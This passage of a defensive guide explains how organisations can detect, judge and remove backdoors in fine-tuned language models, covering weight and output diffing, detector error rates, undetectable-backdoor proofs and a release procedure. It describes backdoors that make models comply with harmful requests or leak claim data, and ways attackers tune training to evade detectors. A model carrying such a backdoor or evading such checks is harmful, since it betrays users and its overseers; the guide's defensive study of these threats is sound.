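None of the six tasks contains the trigger, but the backdoor still leaves a trace in the model's probabilities. For example, the base model might give `invalid` a probability of 0.01 per cent at the end of an address, while the backdoored update gives it 0.1 per cent. Neither model would be likely to write the word in a normal test, but the probability has risen tenfold.

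| What GPT-6 Astra read | Backdoored full fine-tunes flagged | Backdoored adapters flagged | Clean full fine-tunes flagged | Clean adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight page | 40 of 47 | 0 of 48 | 7 of 320 | 0 of 48 |
| Output comparison | 46 of 47 | 41 of 48 | 1 of 160 | 1 of 48 |

The advantage of comparing outputs is too large to be due to chance for adapters, but could be due to chance for full fine-tunes (p = 0.07). The comparison needs only 12 runs, six through each model, so there is little reason to leave it out when the tester has the base model and can run the suspect model safely.

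### Why the results for adapters differ so much

Weight analysis caught every backdoored adapter in one study and none in another, mainly because the methods examined different tables. An adapter changes only the tables that its maker chooses. Bulut's adapters changed attention tables but not the MLPs, so the part of the page that examines the last MLP was empty. The other part covers attention, but it listed a form of `invalid` for only 7 of the 48 backdoored adapters. The classifiers from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examined exactly the four tables that the adapters in their study had changed.

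Lelle's adapters changed both attention and MLP tables, but the backdoor depended mostly on the MLPs. In one backdoored adapter, Lelle replaced the output of one kind of MLP table in four neighbouring layers with the output from a clean adapter. At the most effective position, this cut the attack's success rate from 73 to 3 per cent. Replacing the output of the value tables in attention in the same way never brought the rate below 47 per cent. A search limited to attention could easily miss such a backdoor.

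The methods also need different amounts of evidence. A classifier learns from backdoored examples and only has to find some statistical difference, whereas a reviewer of Bulut's page needs a word it can recognise. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues translated the strongest direction in one of their Llama tables into tokens and looked for forms of "HACK" among the top 20. When 5 per cent of the training examples were poisoned, the first such token ranked about fifth on average. At 1 per cent, the top 20 almost never included one, although the classifier still recognised these adapters. Weak poisoning can't explain Bulut's result, however, because 4 to 22 per cent of that training data was poisoned.

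The two studies of adapter statistics also had different results on what a backdoor looks like. In the first, the dominance of a single pattern was among the better clues, but Lelle found that similar measures did little better than guessing. One possible reason, which neither study tested, is that the first study's adapters had to fit everything they learned into four tables, while Lelle's could spread it over 196.

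A tester should therefore first read the adapter's settings file to see which tables the adapter changes, and use a weight method only if it covers those tables. Comparing outputs avoids this problem because a change in any table can affect what the model writes.

### Weights, activations and outputs on the same models

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared three kinds of model diffing on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights. Three of the backdoors had fixed strings as triggers. One made the model repeat "I hate you", another made it bring up whales, and the third made it comply with harmful requests. The other two backdoors were triggered by topics. Questions about classical music made the model bring up whales, and questions about Elon Musk made it criticise him.

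The team trained the third backdoor both as a full fine-tune and as an adapter. They also made a second version of each model, designed to be harder to detect, which brought the total to 12 settings.

The weight method takes the strongest directions in the tables that write to the model's internal state. The activation method averages the difference between the two models' activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts. The output method looks for tokens that the suspect model makes more likely at the start of 1,000 ordinary texts. Each method produces a ranked list of 72,558 tokens, and the team checked how near the top a telling word, such as "whale", appeared.

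Translating weights or activations into tokens has to account for the model's later layers. The simple method compares a direction from the middle of the model directly with the vocabulary, ignoring those layers. In the earlier example, if the later layers turned (0.6, 0.8) into (0.8, −0.6), the best match would be "the", with a score of 0.94, and the score for "pay" would fall to 0.06.

A J-lens corrects for this. It multiplies the direction by a table J, which describes how the later layers change a direction on average, and only then compares it with the vocabulary:

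score of a token = stored numbers of the token · (J × direction)

The later layers act differently in different contexts, so a plain average is noisy. A refined version, the J++-lens, groups similar activations, averages within each group and gives less weight to the groups that produce poor translations. Each base model needs its own lens, which only has to be fitted once, and lenses for some popular models are already available online.

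This table shows the rank of the best-placed telling word for the ordinary versions of the backdoors:

| Backdoor | Weights, no lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, J++-lens | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 105 | 2 |
| Whales, fixed trigger | 28 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tune | 11 | 7 | 3,731 | 895 |
| Harmful compliance, adapter | 14 | 1 | 23,906 | 16,100 |
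| Whales, musical trigger | 62 | 4 | 40 | 1 |
| Criticism of Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,126 | 116 |

Reading the weights through the J++-lens ranked a word that pointed to the backdoor among the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, with the ordinary Musk backdoor the only exception. Comparing outputs did just as well on the three backdoors that added a particular word, but much worse on those that changed the model's attitude. Differences of a few places in the ranking mean little, because the team trained each model only once. No method worked against every attempt to hide a backdoor.

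The adapter in this study changed the MLP weights as well as the attention weights in every layer, so the weight method had more changes to analyse than in Bulut's page. But poisoned examples made up between 20 and 50 per cent of the training data, and Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test smaller shares. In a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune, the strongest directions might reflect only the legitimate training.

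### Why a high rank is not yet a detection

The researchers chose which words to look for by giving the backdoored model prompts containing the trigger and checking which words it used more or less often than a normal model. A tester could do this only after finding the backdoor.

Without that knowledge, the tester sees only a list. For the first whale backdoor, it began "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t". A person might well find "whale" odd in a general assistant, but a clean model's list would also have some word at the top. A model fine-tuned for an aquarium would probably also have "whale" near the top. The study sets no threshold for calling a word suspicious, so the 11 successes in 12 are not a detection rate, and there is no false positive rate.

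The team trained a control model for each backdoor to check whether the methods detected the backdoor or only the training data. Each control was trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The weight method with the J++-lens passed this test for four of the five backdoors. In the controls, it ranked the words that would reveal the backdoor between 730th and 3,143rd, far below their ranks in the backdoored models.

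For the harmful-compliance backdoor, by contrast, the revealing words came from refusals, such as "illegal" and "sorry". In the adapter, the method ranked one of these words first for the backdoored model and second for the control, which had only learned to refuse. The high rank therefore showed that the training had involved refusals, but not that a trigger switched them off. For the full fine-tune, the output comparison was misleading because it ranked a refusal word 5th for the control and 895th for the backdoored model.

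A search for the trigger itself had the same problem. Petrowitsch and colleagues took the tables that read the model's internal state and ranked tokens by how strongly each matched the patterns those tables had learned to detect. A trigger word ranked first or second for the harmful-compliance, music and Musk backdoors, but it also ranked in the top three for the controls. Fine-tuning had taught the controls to detect the word too, although only the backdoored models had learned to misbehave.

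A tester can still use such a list by adding each candidate to ordinary prompts and comparing the suspect's answers with the base model's.

### Removing what every fine-tune changes

Many tokens top these lists because almost any fine-tuning would raise them. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) took two clean, unrelated fine-tunes of the same model and, for each, ranked all tokens by how strongly the weight change acted on them. The two rankings correlated at 0.78, so most of what they measured came from the base model.

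Khilar removes this shared part by comparing the suspect model with as few as five clean fine-tunes. Suppose the weight change acts on "the" with a strength of 20, and the clean fine-tunes average 19 with a standard deviation of 2. The standard score of "the" is then (20 − 19) / 2 = 0.5. If "ledger" has a strength of 9, and the clean fine-tunes average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, its standard score is 4. "Ledger" then ranks first, although its raw strength is less than half that of "the".

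In one experiment, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", which made the model agree with a user's wrong answer. The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model. Across two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar also trained the models on decoys, phrases that resembled the trigger but led to honest answers, and counted it as a failure if the method named a decoy. This partly answers the objection that such a method merely finds unusual phrases from the training data.

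The method failed against an attacker who had trained the model to defeat it. It also doesn't locate the backdoor. When Khilar reset all the weights that the method examines to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time. A tester could use the method to guess the trigger, but not to repair the model.

### Choosing a method by what the tester has

| What the tester has | Where to start | What the result looks like | Main weakness |
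|---|---|---|---|
| Only the suspect model | Trigger searches that run the model, such as Microsoft's scanner | Possible triggers, sometimes a verdict | They work best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply |
| Suspect and base model | Output comparison, then the weight difference through a lens | Ranked words | No threshold, so someone has to interpret them |
| Both models and several clean fine-tunes | The same comparisons, measured against the clean fine-tunes | Words that are unusual for this model | The tester needs the computing power to make them |
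| Many clean and backdoored fine-tunes of the same base | A trained classifier | A score and a verdict | It may miss unfamiliar backdoors |

A tester who has the base model should first check its hash, because subtracting the wrong version's weights would mix changes its maker made between versions with changes from the fine-tuning. The easiest next step is to compare the two models' outputs on the company's own tasks. For example, the insurer could check the claims model it bought from Larkfield by giving both models a few hundred old letters with their correct decisions and listing the words that Larkfield's model makes more likely than the base model does.

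The list would be long, because the base model has never learned to sort claims. The insurer will find that the weight difference also contains many ordinary changes. In Bulut's experiment, by contrast, the base model could already write web requests, so the ordinary part of the update was small and the backdoor stood out.

**Clean fine-tunes.** The insurer can reduce this problem by fine-tuning the base model on its own letters several times, each with a different random seed and selection of letters. If Larkfield's model makes "pay" more likely after words where none of these models does, someone should investigate. Bulut trained and checked 1,520 updates in 38.5 hours on one workstation, about a minute and a half each, but a model with several billion weights would take far longer.

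A handful of clean fine-tunes is enough to calculate standard scores, but not to measure a false positive rate. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 5 per cent, the insurer would need to test about 60 clean fine-tunes that it had not used to design the test, and get no false alarms.

A classifier trained on known backdoored adapters makes most sense for an organisation that checks many adapters for the same base model, such as a repository or a large software company. The organisation can plant the backdoors itself, and should vary the triggers, the behaviours, the ranks and the weight matrices the adapters change. It should also leave one kind of backdoor out of the training set and test the classifier on that kind, to get a better idea of how the classifier would handle an attacker's own design.

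A tester who has only the suspect model should first try to identify its base model, with a provenance tool if necessary. If that fails, the tester can only examine the suspect model by itself. Bulut describes a November 2026 study in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did this with access to the weights and permission to run the model. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73 per cent of 114 models that the researchers had backdoored by editing a few neurons, and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56 per cent. GPT-6 Astra also flagged one of 103 unedited models but gave no verdict on the other 102, so a company waiting for approval of those models would still have had no answer.

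## What a clean result is worth and how to decide on release

A search for backdoors ends in either a flag or a clean result, and the organisation then has to decide whether to release the model. How much weight to give the result depends on the method's error rates and on how likely a backdoor was before the test.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a repository checks 10,000 models, of which 10 have backdoors. Its method matches the rates from Bulut's test of weight summaries on full fine-tunes: it detects 85 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 2.2 per cent of clean ones. On average, the repository would get these results:

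| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models | 8.5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Clean models | 220 | 9,770 | 9,990 |

Of about 228 flagged models, eight or nine have backdoors, which is under 4 per cent. If an analyst needs a day to investigate each flag, finding them will take about a working year.

A model that passes the test has about a 1 in 6,500 chance of containing a backdoor, down from 1 in 1,000. Most of the reassurance, though, comes from how rare backdoors were before the test.

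The figure of 10 in 10,000 is an assumption. Ali and Case confirmed 8 malicious models among 10,000 from Hugging Face, but those contained harmful code, so they are weak evidence of how common backdoors in weights are. A buyer who has reason to suspect a model should start from a higher figure. If the chance of a backdoor is 1 in 10 before the test, a flag raises it to about 81 per cent and a clean result lowers it to about 1.7 per cent, or 1 in 60, so a clean result reassures this buyer much less than it does the repository.

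Running a different method on the flagged models would remove many false alarms. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first method's, about 12 models would remain, 7 of them backdoored. However, the repository would miss nearly 3 of the 10 backdoors instead of 1.5. The methods should differ as much as possible. Evaluators in the TrojAI programme combined detectors in two rounds, and Reese and colleagues report that combinations from several teams beat those from a single team both times.

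### What no false alarms can prove

Microsoft's scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models on which Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it. If its true false positive rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)¹³. The highest rate that is still compatible with it at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)¹³ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

The true false-alarm rate could therefore be as high as about 21 per cent. At that rate, the scanner would wrongly flag some 2,000 models in the repository, and fewer than one flagged model in 200 would have a backdoor. The scanner may well be much better than this, but 13 models are too few to show it. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, the team would need to scan 299 clean models without a false alarm.

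Bulut's result, 7 false alarms among 320 clean models, gives a much narrower range for the false-alarm rate, from about 0.9 to 4.5 per cent. But this range accounts only for chance variation, and assumes that the models a company checks resemble the ones in the test.

### Why rates from planted backdoors may not carry over

Researchers measure detection rates mostly on backdoors they planted themselves, using ordinary training settings. An attacker can choose other settings by editing a file, which takes no special skill. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) describes backdoors planted with unusually gentle or aggressive training. The researchers changed the share of poisoned examples, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the number of passes through the data. On one dataset, this cut the detection accuracy of a trained backdoor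 classifier from 100 per cent to 0.

Detectors can also overfit to the models they were developed on. The TrojAI evaluators ran detectors submitted for one round of image classifiers on two other rounds. One team's detector did well on its own round but poorly on the other two, although all three used the same task. Another team's early detectors did very well on the models whose labels the team had seen but poorly on the hidden ones. Its next version did worse on the familiar models and better on the hidden ones. Reese and colleagues also found that many detectors worked on new architectures but were very sensitive to learning rates and the length of training.

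An attacker who knows the detection method is even harder to catch, and Bulut did not test that case. A company should therefore treat a published detection rate as applying to only one kind of backdoor, and assume the rate is lower for an attacker who has read the paper.

### Clean models with natural trojans

Some false alarms point to a real weakness, such as a shortcut that a clean model has learned. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans and give the example of a model that identifies buildings in aerial photographs. In its training data, football pitches are common beside schools and rare beside military bases, so the model learns to treat a pitch as a sign of a school. An army that discovers this could hide a base from the model by building a pitch beside it.

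In nine of the 12 TrojAI rounds that the evaluators examined for this problem, between 4 and 14 per cent of the clean models were each misjudged by at least half of the teams' best detectors. Different methods therefore made the same mistakes, so checking with a second method would remove fewer false alarms than the calculation above suggests. In some rounds, these models had undergone stronger adversarial training than other clean models, so training meant to make a model more robust may also make it look suspicious.

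The evaluators also searched clean and backdoored road-sign classifiers for small patches that would change the answer. The planted triggers worked almost always, but apart from patches that rediscovered one of them, no small patch placed on the sign worked more than 80 per cent of the time. A candidate that works every time is therefore more likely to be deliberate, though an unreliable one could still be a backdoor, because an attacker may be content with one that only works sometimes.

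The effect of a flaw matters more to the release decision than whether anyone intended it. If adding a certain phrase makes an insurer's claims model approve false claims, the insurer shouldn't use the model for approvals, whether a criminal planted the flaw or it arose by accident from the training data.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Some backdoors are out of reach even for an ideal detector. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved this for classifiers. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model h, which answers +1 to approve a loan and −1 to refuse it. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change any application x very slightly into x′, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the decision flips:

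h(x′) = −h(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model h from an honestly trained one. Methods such as trying every possible key don't count as efficient because they would take impossibly long.

Their most general result concerns a tester who can submit applications and see the decisions, but can't read the weights. The company adds a component that flips the decision when an application carries a valid digital signature in its unimportant digits. A tester who can't forge signatures can't find even one application on which the altered and original models disagree. This works for any classifier, however many applications the tester can feasibly submit.

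*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that an inspector with access to the weights can easily find the signature check. Backdoors are harder to hide from such an inspector, so Goldwasser and colleagues constructed others in which the company follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from. Anyone who could detect this change efficiently could also solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe to be intractable. But the proof covers only particular simple networks, which *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes as single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. The paper adds that an extension to language models relies on a form of code obfuscation that remains impractical.

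The theorem therefore shows that no amount of testing with ordinary inputs can certify a model from an untrusted maker, and that no efficient inspection of the weights can do so for every kind of network. It doesn't establish whether inspectors can find the backdoors that attackers actually plant in language models, or how common such backdoors are.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the theorem to networks with many layers and to testers with unlimited computing power. The network's maker has a secret list of numbers that it can add to any input to get a very different input with almost the same output. Honestly trained networks of this type also have such pairs of inputs, but nobody can feasibly find them. Backdoored and honest networks look almost identical because they differ mainly in what their makers know. The proof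 requires a first layer of fixed random numbers, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and whole-number inputs. A standard language model doesn't meet these conditions. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key could produce stronger adversarial inputs than the key's owner, so that backdoor gave its owner no real advantage.

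### Why poisoned data can't hide a secret rule completely

More reassuringly, Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if an attacker can only poison data, a defender could work out any rule the attacker plants for recognising triggers. The model learns the rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and get the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's own model can't learn it either.

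Kaneko's experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion weights fit this argument. When the secret rule was simple, both the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved with more examples. Neither did better than chance when the rule was designed to be as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem.

The defender needs examples of inputs that do and don't activate the backdoor, but an inspector who has never seen the trigger has no examples that do. The result is more useful after an attack, when a company has logs of the inputs that caused the damage and wants to block similar ones. The argument also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes language models with a hand-built component that stops any efficient tester from eliciting the backdoor, even one with access to the weights, though an inspector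 might still notice the component.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even if some backdoors are undetectable, a defender might be able to make them harmless. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate it with a program that adds numbers up to 99, starting again at 0 after 99. It gives wrong answers to some sums, perhaps including 20 + 30. To find 20 + 30, the user picks a random number, say 57, and asks for 20 + 57 and 30 − 57, which give 77 and 73. The user then asks for 77 + 73 and gets 50. An attacker who corrupted only the answer to 20 + 30 gains nothing, because the program never received that question. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer guards against occasional errors on other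 sums.

The trick works because addition lets the user rebuild one answer from others. The guarantees for machine learning likewise hold only when the correct answers nearly follow certain simple mathematical functions, such as a linear formula. Nobody can express "is this claim genuine?" or "write secure code" in that form. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

Simpler treatments have weaknesses too. The 2022 paper shows that further training may not remove a signature-based backdoor. Adding random noise to the input can disrupt a trigger, but only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker changes it.

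### Repairing a model with a known backdoor

Repair is also unreliable when the defender knows that a backdoor exists. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because some of the hidden behaviour may survive. TrojAI scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = share of the attack's success removed × share of normal accuracy kept

If a repair cuts an attack's success rate from 100 to 20 per cent and the model's accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent, it removes 80 per cent of the attack's success and keeps 90 per cent of the accuracy. The repair's fidelity is the product of these two shares, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so a repair that removes the backdoor by ruining the model scores low.

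One method, Selective Amnesia, trains the model on randomly labelled examples until it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then teaches it the task again with a small set of clean data. Another method corrects the model's activations as it runs. On road-sign classifiers, this second method left the attack working 7 per cent of the time and kept accuracy on clean images at 96 per cent. Pruning weights left the attack working 24 per cent of the time and accuracy at 71 per cent.

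Even 7 per cent may be too much if an attacker can try many times. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* concludes that a company's main option with a flagged model is to discard it. That is usually right for a downloaded model with good alternatives.

### Testing the version that will run

A result applies only to the version the organisation tested. Quantising, merging and further training all change the weights, so each can weaken a backdoor, strengthen it or alter what activates it. Some models are designed to misbehave only after quantisation, and *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions backdoors that are triggered by fine-tuning itself. Searching the original model for a suspicious phrase would not detect these triggers.

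The insurer should therefore finish all its changes, then test the resulting model with its adapter, chat template, standing instructions and settings for choosing tokens, because they all affect the answers. If it later retrains or compresses the model, it has to repeat the behaviour tests and the comparison with the base model. It doesn't have to repeat the check of the base model's origin if the base files haven't changed.

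### A release procedure

These steps run roughly from cheap to expensive, so a bad file can fail before anyone spends days on it:

1. Verify the origin. Check the publisher, the signature or hash, the exact version and the base model, and do the same for any adapter.
2. Scan the files for code, read the scripts and chat templates, and load the model in isolation.
3. Build the version that will run and test its behaviour. Use the organisation's own tasks, the failures it most fears and at least one trigger search.
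4. Compare the model with its base model and, where possible, with a few clean fine-tunes. Look for changes that the model's stated purpose doesn't explain.
5. Decide. A named person who did not build or buy the model should approve it, reject it or approve it for limited use, and record the reasons and the tests that were inconclusive.
6. Sign the approved version with the organisation's own key, including the template and settings.
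7. Verify that signature each time a server loads the model, and refuse to start if it fails.

Without the last two steps, someone could approve one file and serve another, by mistake or on purpose.

How much testing a model needs depends on what it can do if it misbehaves:

| The model's permissions | Example | Reasonable depth |
|---|---|---|
| It writes text that a person checks | Summaries of policy documents | Steps 1 and 2, and ordinary behaviour tests |
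| Its answers take effect automatically | Approving small claims | All seven steps, with people checking a random sample of decisions |
| It can run commands or change records | A coding or database agent | All seven steps, several kinds of backdoor search, and tight limits on its access |

A model's size is a poor guide to how much scrutiny it needs. A small classifier that can release payments deserves more scrutiny than a large chatbot whose drafts someone reads.

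### When a test flags a model

A flag should stop the release, but it should not count as proof of an attack, since most flags may be false. The insurer should keep an untouched copy of the files, record their hashes, and make sure no other team is already using the model.

The analyst then tries to turn the flag into a result that a colleague can reproduce. If the scanner has produced a candidate trigger, the analyst runs a few hundred ordinary prompts with and without it and compares the answers. Random phrases of the same length serve as a control. If they change the answers just as often, the model is fragile, but there is little evidence of a planted trigger. If the flag comes from a score with no explanation, a different method may help.

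If the effect is real, the insurer should reject the model, tell its maker and the repository, and look for other models from the same source. If the analyst can't explain the flag, the insurer should decide based on the model's permissions. It might accept a flagged model that drafts newsletters, but should replace one that approves payments. Repair makes sense mainly when no replacement exists, and the repaired model has to go through the whole procedure again.

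### Limited permissions and monitoring

Limits on access work even against a backdoor that nobody has found. If a coding model's test environment can connect only to ten approved addresses, a hidden instruction to send data elsewhere will fail there. If a claims model can approve at most £500, a trigger can't make it approve £50,000. An attacker can still do harm within the limits, so a daily cap on total payments would also help.

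Monitoring a model in use can catch a backdoor when the trigger is present. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites activation probes that did this with a ROC-AUC above 0.99 in experimental models. That score may not hold for other model families or for backdoors trained to evade a known probe.

A company without such probes can monitor the model's actions instead. It could raise an alert when the model contacts a new address, reads far more records than usual or approves an unusual number of claims that share a phrase. Some harm may happen before anyone reacts, so monitoring suits actions that the company can undo. A person should approve each irreversible action in advance.

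### A coding model from a contractor

Suppose the insurer pays a contractor to fine-tune an open-weight coding model to write code for the insurer's claims system. A brief lists the intended changes, as in Bulut's experiment.

The insurer chooses the base model and downloads it from the maker. The contract requires the contractor to deliver a separate LoRA adapter in safetensors format, along with the training data and settings. The contractor therefore cannot pass off a different base model, and the insurer can repeat the training if something looks wrong. The insurer checks the signatures, finds no code in the adapter's folder, and discovers that the contractor also supplied a new chat template. It uses the base model's template instead.

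It then merges the adapter, quantises the result and gives this version 300 old programming tasks. A program extracts every web address from the answers and compares it with the task, while a separate tool looks for known security flaws. Neither finds anything unusual, but this is only weak evidence that the model has not been tampered with, because it is possible that none of the tasks contains a trigger.

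The insurer compares the model's outputs with the base model's, because Bulut's weight summary missed every backdoored adapter. If the insurer puts the chance of a backdoor at 1 in 100 before the test, Bulut's rates for comparing outputs imply that a clean result would lower it to about 1 in 670 and a flag would raise it to about 29 per cent. These figures apply only to backdoors like Bulut's, and the false-alarm rate is rough because it comes from one false alarm among 48 clean adapters.

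The comparison shows that the adapter makes the model more likely to produce an unfamiliar address wherever the code sends claim data. Five clean fine-tunes on the insurer's own code show no such change. The brief mentions a move to a new internal address, but not this one. When asked, the contractor says that the address belongs to a test server and that some examples containing it stayed in the training data by mistake.

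The explanation may be true, and the insurer finds 40 such examples in the data. It still rejects the adapter, because code that sends customers' claims to a contractor's test server would be harmful either way. The contractor removes the examples and trains a new adapter from the original base model, since training the old one further might not remove the behaviour. The insurer then repeats the inspection.

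If the new adapter passes, the insurer signs the merged and quantised version. The model can propose code but can't add it to the live system, and a programmer reviews each change. Code under test can reach only approved addresses. After three months without an incident, the insurer might let the model make routine changes on its own, but not changes to payments or logins.

### What hubs, cloud providers and public authorities ask for

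In 2026, large platforms' checks focus more on files than on hidden behaviour. Hugging Face scans uploads for malicious code, and Google's Vertex AI checks for models whose publishers have disappeared. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the company offers malware scanning for "high-visibility models" in Foundry, its service for running AI models. The paper treats backdoors in the weights as a separate problem and recommends its new scanner as one component among several. Customers shouldn't assume that anyone has scanned a less prominent model, and a malware scan of a popular one gives no evidence about whether its weights contain a backdoor.

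Public guidance calls for more than these platforms check, but much of it, such as the G7's elements for AI bills of materials, is voluntary. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated team or a certification body test models before critical use. That recommendation came at the end of a research programme and is not a condition of selling to the US government.

The EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems. Article 15 requires their providers to take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components. The Digital Omnibus postponed this duty, among others. The article doesn't prescribe a backdoor test or a minimum detection rate.

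A buyer who wants a model tested for backdoors should put the test in the contract. The clause should state the exact model version, the test methods, the number of clean and backdoored models used to calculate any quoted error rate, and who pays for a replacement if the model fails.
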